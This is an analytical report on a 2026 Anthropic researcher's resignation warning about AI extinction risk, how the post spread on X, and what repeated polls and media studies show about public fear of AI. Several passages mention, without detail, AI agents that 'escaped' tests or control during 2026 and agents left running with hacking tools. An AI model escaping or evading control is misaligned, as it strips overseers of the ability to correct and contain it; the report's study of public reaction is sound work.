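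About 83 minutes later, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed, estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. (The gap is calculated from the two posts' ID numbers, since X includes the time of posting in each ID.) Later that evening, in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Revkin (2026) urged readers of a sustainability newsletter to read the thread.

By Wednesday, September 9, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had also backed Coxon. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and added in a thread archived by The Code that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that day, wrote that he expected humans to lose control permanently if companies built superintelligence without better ways of aligning it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Christiano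 and reports that Coxon's post had over 110 million views.

Television and the general press also covered the story. PBS ran the Associated Press report on Wednesday afternoon as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC and the Guardian among the outlets that reported Hubinger's estimate. Coxon gave an interview to Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to.

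The first rebuttals appeared on the same day. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system: AI agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. Newport doesn't believe such agents could become superintelligent on their own. But the essay is hardly calming, since Newport also tells readers they should be angry and approves of a boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic.

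On Thursday, September 10, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, published a more measured reply, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). It calls the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but treats cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks as serious questions. Lambert's technical objection is that recursive self-improvement will be "lossy", because AI agents will speed up some parts of research enormously while human bottlenecks and the models' weak intuition and creativity hold back the rest. Lambert doesn't doubt Coxon's sincerity, but thinks many people at the labs, especially Anthropic, are out of touch.

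Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. By that evening, the post had 159 million views and Hubinger's reply had 41 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

On Friday Thorne (2026) argued in *The Birth of a Panic* that political interests had orchestrated the panic. By Saturday observers disagreed about how big the event was. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described intense worry in offices and around dinner tables, while the writer Claire Berlinski, sharing Josh of Arc's essay, saw only "a minor social media brouhaha". On Sunday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to paddo, Amodei had published an essay the day before in which he agreed with Coxon's diagnosis but rejected a halt to training.

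### What the view counts show

X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so a person who scrolls past it twice can count twice. Some reports nevertheless treated the 100 million views of Coxon's post as 100 million people. Lichtenberg treats the accounts that saw the post as evidence that extinction has become an acceptable subject in politics, but the view count can't support that because it doesn't measure what viewers believe.

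The view counts are better evidence of when the post spread. Of the 169 million views that paddo recorded on Sunday morning, about 94% had come by Thursday evening, roughly 49 hours after Coxon posted. The remaining 10 million took about two and a half days. Each round of views was therefore producing a smaller one (a gain below one) well before the week was over. Views may have slowed because people got bored, X favors new posts, or most of the users likely to see the post had already seen it.

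Reposts per view give a rough idea of how eager viewers were to pass a warning on. Sharma's post got about one repost for every 200 views. Coxon's got about one for every 1,030, based on paddo's count of 164,000 reposts and 169 million views. Viewers were apparently less inclined to share Coxon's post than Sharma's.

The lower repost rate suggests that the extra reach of Coxon's post didn't come from each viewer being more likely to share it. People with large followings may have shared the post, X's ranking system may have shown it to more people, or readers may have arrived from news stories. The lower rate doesn't show that Coxon's message was weaker, because a post that spreads far beyond its most interested readers will usually be reposted by a smaller share of the people who see it.

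### Why this warning and not the others?

Commentators have credited the spread to insiders who confirmed the warning, to public hostility towards data centers, to the escapes over the summer, to better models, and to luck in who shared the post first. Comparing Coxon's warning with earlier ones helps to narrow this down:

| Warning | Backing from senior insiders | Labs had announced escapes from tests | Most Americans opposed data centers | Views on X |
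|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | No | No | No single count |
| Leike, May 2024 | Little | No | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Little | No | Opinion was just turning | About 1 million |
| Pachocki, September 6, 2026 | He was one | Yes | Yes | No single count |
| Coxon, September 8, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million |

Pachocki's essay is the most useful comparison. He was far more senior than Coxon and wrote about the same danger two days earlier, when the public mood, the recent incidents and the available models were practically the same. Newton took his warning seriously, but says Coxon's post brought the subject to the center of conversation. The background conditions may therefore explain why a warning could spread so far in September when Sharma's had not in February, but they can't explain why Coxon's warning did so rather than Pachocki's.

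#### The background: data centers, escapes and better models

Lambert argues that warnings spread in 2026, when earlier ones had not, because the Hugging Face attack and results such as the one on Navier–Stokes had raised the stakes. The timing fits, but hostility to data centers could also explain the change. All of these shifted between February and September, so one before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

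Hostility to data centers has the weakest direct link to the warning. A high electricity bill gives people a reason to distrust AI companies, but little reason to think that AI will kill everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which counted 142 million views of Coxon's thread after about 36 hours, notes that the backlash had until then centered on tangible costs such as jobs and power bills. If hostility to data centers prepared the audience for Coxon, accounts that had earlier complained about them should have shared the thread more often than similar accounts that hadn't. The thread should also have spread less in countries without such disputes.

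The escapes are more closely linked to the thread's spread. Marks cited them in support of Coxon, and they were small, real examples of a loss of control that had been hypothetical. Researchers could test their influence by asking people who shared the thread whether they had heard of the Hugging Face attack before they saw it. It is harder to attribute the spread directly to better models, because Axios says that most people find AI only modestly useful. Few of them can have noticed the progress themselves, though they may have read about it.

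#### Confirmation by people still at the labs

paddo argues that the thread spread because Hubinger and others confirmed it while earlier resignations had met with silence from colleagues. This has more going for it than the background explanations. It separates Coxon from Leike and Sharma, and Hubinger's reply alone got nearly seven times as many views as Leike's resignation. It also fits Newton's own reaction, since Coxon's post made little impression on Newton at first.

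But insiders had confirmed the danger before. Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on slowing development in July 2026. Hubinger's estimate wasn't new either. Newton points out that Hubinger had issued similar warnings since 2022, and Nolan cites a survey from that year in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from a loss of control over AI. The September episode was unusual because a serving employee publicly agreed with an accusation against his own employer within hours and gave a numerical estimate.

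X presumably has view counts for every minute, which could largely settle how much Hubinger's confirmation mattered. If Coxon's thread spread slowly for the first 83 minutes and sped up after Hubinger replied, the confirmation drove much of its spread. If the thread was already spreading fast before the reply, the confirmation mattered less. The published counts don't show which happened, because the earliest ones were already about 100 million.

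Giving up his shares may have made Coxon more believable later, but it can't explain why his warning spread on the first night, because he didn't tell Axios about it until Wednesday.

#### Luck and a well-timed launch

Coxon's thread had help at the start. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story about him 18 minutes before he posted, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. The same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released a long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety groups for support in advance, and considers this normal practice. Lambert rejects the idea of a conspiracy because nobody involved seems to have expected the result.

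A planned launch can explain a good start, but campaigners often plan launches and very few reach 100 million views. Small differences in how much people share a post can lead to large differences in total views, so a post with 28 times the reach doesn't need a cause 28 times as strong. Suppose two posts each start with 1 million views, and each round of views leads to another round that is a fixed fraction of its size. If that fraction is called the gain, the total is 1 million/(1 − gain). Leike's 6.1 million views would require a gain of 0.84, and Coxon's 169 million a gain of 0.994, which is only 19% higher. If both had started with 100,000 views, the gains would differ by less than 2%. The starting figures are invented, and real gain doesn't stay constant.

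So luck may have mattered a lot, but this is hard to test because nobody can post the same resignation twice to the same public. The nearest substitute would be to compare many similar warnings from the same few months, using records of who shared each one first. If warnings with similar content, authors and early endorsements still differed a hundredfold in reach, luck would be a good explanation for much of Coxon's success.

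Confirmation by insiders probably mattered most among the causes that set Coxon apart, and the escapes probably did more than data centers to prepare the audience. Neither judgment is very secure, because both rest on a handful of warnings that differed in many ways at once.

### How long the attention lasted

People kept discussing the warning after the surge in views ended. On September 18, *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of discussion absurd and irresponsible. On October 5, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 retold them a day later in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). SmarterArticles was still writing about the warning on October 12. In Prospect magazine, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* blamed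 the AI industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity.

So writers remained interested for at least a month, but their articles don't show how many readers did. Weekly counts of searches and news stories through December would be much better evidence. They would need to cover AI risk in general as well as Coxon's name, because people could easily forget who he was and still worry about what he said.

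## Is the public more afraid than it was, and does the fear last?

Opinion polls show what people believe better than view counts do, but a single poll can't show whether fear is growing. That requires asking similar samples the same question at different times, and Our World in Data notes that few surveys about AI do this.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who felt more concerned rose sharply once, between 2022 and 2023, and has hardly changed since. The polling company YouGov has asked how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November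 (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives two for 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked again at the start of April 2026.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (December) |
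| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 45% (April) |

About as many Americans were concerned about extinction in April 2026 as three years earlier, with a dip in between. YouGov's smaller polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is about 5.5 points. The ten-point drop by December 2024 is too big to be chance. The 6-point rise in the spring of 2025 is barely larger than the margin, and the change from 43% to 45% could easily be noise. The share who were "very concerned" changed even less, from 19% in April 2023 to 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

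The jump in Pew's surveys came around the time ChatGPT and the first open letters appeared. Two annual surveys can't show which of these mattered more, or whether either did.

Pew's overall figure has been flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. These subgroups are much smaller than the full sample, but the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell in each of the three surveys after 2023, so the decline probably isn't just noise. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise among young adults with a different question. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

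Pew's question measures unease about AI in daily life, which is a poor stand-in for fear of extinction. In 2023 the two attitudes varied with age in opposite directions. Young adults were the least likely age group to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited, but in a second YouGov poll that April they were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%).

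Answers to some other repeated questions have barely changed either. When YouGov (2024) asked people to pick words for how they felt about AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 22% "scared". In April 2026 the figures were 54% and 23%. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the following April. Fear for jobs has grown more clearly. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. On a similar Pew question, the share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

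All of these polls sampled mostly different people each time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead surveyed the same panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. This suggests that the survey could detect a quick change in opinion about AI, but it found none on AI's impact on the country.

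### The polls after Coxon's thread

The news outlet Politico was running a poll within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. That adds up to 63%, which news reports described as about two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its title goes further than the poll, because someone who calls a risk moderate isn't necessarily terrified of it.

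Soon after, on September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for the *Economist* from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The highest figure came on September 30, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat).

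These numbers are big, but most have no earlier figure to compare them with. Where one exists, the change is mostly small. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. An AP-NORC poll in the autumn found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought it was moving too quickly. By June, according to The Washington Stand, 68% of women and 58% of men had given Pew a similar answer, or about 63% overall. So most of the public already held this view before September.

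Concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, this rise alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure. But comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't show when liberals changed their minds, and some or all of the rise may have come before Coxon posted anything.

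The change may also have spread unevenly because of politics. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and if conservatives follow his lead while liberals are influenced by each other, alarm would keep spreading among liberals but fade among conservatives. Politico's figures fit this only loosely. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity almost certain.

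Worry seems to be rising outside the United States too. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same series of warnings.

### How wording moves the answers

Much of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September comes from differences between the questions, so the two polls don't show that fear of extinction rose by that much.

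In YouGov's poll 18% answered "not sure", compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents who gave no opinion. Excluding them gives 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, so they account for roughly 8 points of the difference. The two questions also describe different events. An AI system could "potentially threaten" human survival without ending the human race, and a threat is easier to be concerned about. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may have been thinking of people misusing AI, since 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Some of the remaining 20 points may be a real increase, but nobody can tell how much without asking one of the two questions again.

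Being "concerned about the possibility" of extinction also isn't an estimate of its probability, since people may answer according to how bad it would be rather than how likely they think it is. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully say "very concerned", because the event would kill everyone they know. YouGov's second poll in April 2023 asked about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of extinction, and the answers sometimes differed. For example, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures happened to be close, at 44% and 46%.

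In the same poll, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Few of them had probably changed their plans because of it, so telling a pollster that one is concerned may not be a sign of much fear.

Naming a cause also makes people more worried. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, 43% were concerned, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. If people were judging probability, the second figure should not be higher, because nuclear extinction is one way for the human race to end. A specific cause may raise concern by bringing a picture to mind. The effect appears much smaller for AI. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology"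 would end the human race, compared with 45% for AI in April 2026, a difference within the margin of error.

Some changes of wording make little difference. After complaints that its first question about extinction came straight after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", YouGov removed the earlier question for its second poll and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the open letter, and 60% when it cited both the letter and its critics.

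Changing the available answers has a much larger effect. Politico asked respondents whether to pause AI development because AI is already "good enough" or continue for the sake of the benefits, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered four options later the same month, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Support for a pause was lower in both polls than the 57% from 2023, probably because the options differed, since support is unlikely to have collapsed during the biggest wave of alarm so far.

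#### A reported fall from 67% to 36%

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. If the drop is real, it would be the largest change in any poll on AI risk, about three times the biggest change in YouGov's series. Most other recent evidence shows concern rising.

A change in the question could easily produce a gap of this size. In April 2023, when YouGov asked about each cause of extinction separately, 53% were concerned about a pandemic. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three most likely causes from a list, and 26% picked a pandemic. For climate change, the figures were 52% and 34%. The second question made people choose, so its lower figures don't show that half the people who had feared a pandemic stopped fearing one. The foundation's two figures aren't good evidence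 that fear has faded unless they come from the same wording, the same answer options and similar samples.

### Believing it and caring about it

Salience is how much attention people give an issue and how much it affects their votes. A person can believe AI is dangerous and still never think about it between polls.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it was likely and ranked AI that high. So most of the people who ranked AI highly were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs or power bills.

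Some of the quarter who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may not mean it very seriously, like many of those who are concerned about aliens. Others may mean it but think that extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can do anything about it. People could also choose only two issues, so worry about AI counted only if it outranked concerns like the cost of living. In a new wave of alarm, those who think nothing can be done might start voting on AI once a party offered a plan, but those who never meant it would not.

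Salience matters to the feedback loop because politicians have more reason to respond to an issue that decides votes than to one that people merely agree about. Salience can also change faster than belief. In a discussion of the poll, The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter that much to voters.

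There was a warning in September 2026 but no disaster, so it isn't clear what the comparison implies. Politico's and Quinnipiac's headline figures measure belief, which was already common in June. If The Argument repeated its ranking question and AI had risen from 6% to 15%, that would be a bigger political change than anything in the autumn's headline figures.

### Theories that predict fading

Several theories from political science and psychology predict that public worry will subside even if the problem remains. They disagree about what exactly subsides.

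The economist Anthony Downs proposed the best-known model of how public attention to a problem rises and fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists for some time before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving it quickly. They gradually realize what a solution would cost, and interest declines as they get discouraged, bored or threatened. For a long time afterward, the issue gets more attention than it did before the cycle started, and it occasionally recaptures the public's interest.

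Downs thought issues were most likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from the problem in daily life, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem isn't exciting enough to hold attention. Extinction from AI fits the first two conditions well. The third is less clear, because films about killer robots have been popular for decades. Job losses and electricity bills affect people directly, so on Downs's account worry about them should outlast worry about extinction. YouGov's figures, which dipped by late 2024 and then recovered, look a little like his cycle. Pew's don't, but his theory is about attention, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

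Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model (1995) is about what people want from government:

demand for more policy = preferred amount of policy − current amount

If the government spends more on defense and people's preferred amount stays the same, spending moves closer to that amount and fewer people ask for more. This is negative feedback, like a thermostat that turns the heating off once the room is warm. If opinion on AI works the same way, calls for regulation will persist until governments visibly regulate, and then weaken, whether or not the rules make anyone safer. The first part of this prediction fits the data so far. In the Annenberg panel, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in early 2026 and 68% in the summer.

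The thermostat is compatible with the idea that an official response can itself frighten people, as it did at Love Canal. A new law might convince people that AI is more dangerous than they had thought and also satisfy their wish for the government to do something. A researcher would then see alarm cooling if they asked only about regulation, but rising if they asked only about danger.

The "finite pool of worry" is the idea that people can only worry so much, so a war or a recession would push AI out of their minds. A simple version of it fits poorly with YouGov's poll of April 2023. If concern about each of the nine causes of extinction were independent of concern about the others, fewer than one person in 1,000 would be concerned about all nine, and about 0.3% would be concerned about none. In fact one in ten were concerned about all nine, and 17% about none. Some people worry about nearly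 everything and others about nothing, although some respondents may just have ticked the same box all the way down. This doesn't refute the theory, because people may have pools of different sizes, and the theory is about what happens to one person when a new worry arrives. The best test came with Covid-19. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change but didn't reduce worry about it. If AI works the same way, a rival crisis would make people think less about AI risk without much changing their belief in it.

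Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes why technology scares recur. A new technology spreads, people fear for some vulnerable group (usually children), and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start nearly from scratch, making little use of earlier research on radio or television, and before they can give useful advice a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again. Social media displaced video games in this way. It is harder to see what would displace AI, because the newest worrying technology is usually another AI system. Each release could restart the cycle with AI still the source of fear. Orben's history is also mostly about harm to users, so it applies less well to a technology whose own makers warn that it could kill everybody.

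### What the polls imply about the gain

Concern in Pew's surveys jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed almost exactly where it was for three years. It would have kept rising if the gain were above 1, and the effect of a single shock would have faded if the gain were below 1.

This is hard to explain as a single shock that people kept passing on to each other. With a weekly gain of 0.9, a jump of 14 points would shrink to less than a tenth of a point within a year. For 12 of the 14 points to remain after 150 weeks, the gain would have to be about 0.999, and it would be quite a coincidence for it to be so close to 1 without exceeding it. There are two more natural explanations. Perhaps people changed their minds about AI in 2023 and had no reason to change them back, in which case their concern didn't need other people's worry to sustain it. Or perhaps the flow of worrying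 news rose permanently once chatbots were everywhere. In that case we can't work out the gain from the polls, because an extra 7 points of news a week with a gain of 0.5 would lead to the same plateau as an extra 1.4 points with a gain of 0.9.

The repeated polls are good evidence against runaway alarm in the American public as a whole between 2023 and the summer of 2026, but we can learn little from them about whether feedback did nothing, doubled the effect of the news, or multiplied it by ten. Annual surveys also miss any rise in alarm that fades within a few weeks.

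Young adults are the most likely exception, since their concern kept rising. But a feedback gain above 1 should make each increase larger than the last, and in Pew's data their concern rose by 8 points in each of the last two years, from 39% to 47% to 55%. Gallup's increases for the same age group were 9 and 11 points, a difference too small to mean much. Steady bad news about entry-level jobs would explain these numbers at least as well as alarm feeding on itself.

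There is far too little data for the period since September 8. The four American polls dated September all came within about three weeks of Coxon's thread, so they can show a jump but not what followed it. Even with a weekly gain of 1.1, a shock would have grown by only about a third in that time. Quinnipiac's unchanged figure for harm in daily life suggests that general attitudes weren't escalating, but the rise among liberals leaves open the possibility that fear of extinction was growing.

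The most useful next data would come from YouGov asking all adults its extinction question again, with the same wording, in the winter and in the spring of 2027. If the figure is back near 45%, the September alarm has faded. If it rises and then levels off, that would look like another step of the kind Pew recorded in 2023. If it keeps rising, the gain might be above 1, meaning that each round of alarm produces a larger one. But AI agents have also kept escaping control and companies have kept disclosing it, so a steady rise could simply be people reacting to the news.

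## Do news reports and frightening messages change what people think and do?

Repeated polls can show whether concern rose, but not why. For alarm to feed on itself through the news, coverage has to worry people, and some of them have to act in ways that produce more coverage. Researchers have tested both steps, but the studies of AI coverage mostly use data from 2022 to 2024, and the studies of fear and action come mainly from health campaigns.

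### What AI news contains, and whether bad news spreads further

Extinction is a fairly small part of the news about AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that reported harm and to sort the harms into seven categories, and checked its output against samples they had labeled by hand. One article can count in several categories.

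In American outlets, 37% of these articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31% covered malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and 20% covered the safety failures and limitations of AI systems. This last category includes both loss of human control and chatbots that work badly, so warnings of extinction probably made up well under 20%.

The mix varied between countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles but only 25% of the Israeli ones. Malicious uses appeared most often in Australia (39%) and least often in the United States.

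Coverage also varied with politics. Malicious uses appeared in 43% of the articles from right-wing American outlets, which often accused the government of making AI "woke" or using it to suppress conservative views. They appeared in 36% of the articles from left-wing outlets, which worried that AI would push a far-right agenda. When covering safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak guardrails, and right-wing outlets about AI that could wipe out humanity.

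This is surprising, because concern about extinction has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives. Coverage may have changed after October 2024, or people may get their views on extinction from sources other than the news, such as party leaders. The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, and Allaham and colleagues give examples of the contrast but don't count how many articles fit it. They could also download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

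A study of harms leaves out positive articles, so it can't show the overall tone of coverage. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so, and posts on TikTok and Reddit paid little attention to risks. Health is probably one of the more hopeful subjects in AI news, but Dubèl and colleagues found that in Dutch coverage of ChatGPT in 2023, the share of negative sentences about it fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

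So these studies show no sign that coverage was getting steadily more frightening up to 2024, even though bad news attracts readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analyzes randomized tests from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait, in which readers saw different headlines for the same story. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, adding negative words to headlines in such tests increases the share of readers who click. A 2024 article, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, found what its title says and points out that such sharing would give journalists a reason to write more negative stories.

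None of this research was about AI, and clicking on a headline doesn't show that the reader believes it. If readers have always preferred gloomy headlines, the news will always be gloomier than the world, but it won't necessarily get gloomier every year. The preference matters more when there is a new threat to report, because the worst version of the story will then spread furthest. Whether that adds to alarm depends on how the story affects its readers.

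### Do readers adopt what they read?

The Dutch panel study is the most direct test of this outside a laboratory. Dubèl and colleagues took their predictions from theories of moral panic. They expected coverage of ChatGPT to increase, more people to hear of it, and heavier news readers to hear of it sooner. They also expected people to see ChatGPT as increasingly influential and view it more negatively, and newspaper readers to adopt their papers' opinions.

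They surveyed the panel four times between January and October 2023, as it shrank from 1,212 people to 750. To estimate what each person had read, they multiplied the number of days a week that person used each of 17 print and online outlets by the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet had run in the previous four weeks. For the other predictions, they also multiplied by the tone of those articles or by how strongly worded the articles were.

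The predictions about awareness held up. The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 54% of people with high news exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. Almost all the other predictions failed. Coverage rose at first, then declined, and news stories didn't portray ChatGPT as more influential as the months passed. People who read more negative coverage didn't become more negative.

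This last result is fairly precise. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to negative coverage changed people's views by no more than about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, in either direction (a 95% range calculated from the published estimate). Views also carried over from one survey to the next, so the views of a person who kept reading the extra coverage could shift further, but even at the edge of that range the total shift would be about a third of a point.

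On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT would make society worse) to 7 (it would make society better), the mean fell from 3.58 at the start of the year to 3.32 in March and April, and was back at 3.59 by the autumn. The open letter asking for a pause came out in March, so the dip could be a brief scare that faded. It could also come from a change in who was answering, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT got the question and many of them had just learned about it. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more positive views, but their model predicts each answer from the previous one, so the trend they measure starts from the spring low.

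The null result may be partly due to the crude measure of exposure, which relies on what people said in the first survey about their usual reading habits. Nobody recorded which articles they opened. Errors in such a measure tend to hide real effects. But the same measure did detect that news readers learned about ChatGPT sooner, so it isn't worthless.

The bigger problem is that the study covered only one country and one product, in a year when the coverage was fairly calm. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that data from a period without a panic may be unsuitable for testing whether the media drive panics. They offer three explanations for the calm. ChatGPT may have seemed to threaten skilled workers more than the vulnerable groups that moral panics usually center on. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology better. Or the panic may not have happened yet, perhaps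 because few children were using chatbots. The events of 2026 make the third explanation look more plausible, though the alarm then was about extinction and the panic they had in mind was about children.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Many critics of extinction warnings object mainly that they distract people from AI's present risks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If this distraction hypothesis is right, people who hear more about catastrophe will care less about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

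Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts, all about AI as a catastrophic risk, all about its present harms, or all about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

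Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many some will look significant by luck, so they also report results corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings, compared with seeing no headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
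| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
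| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

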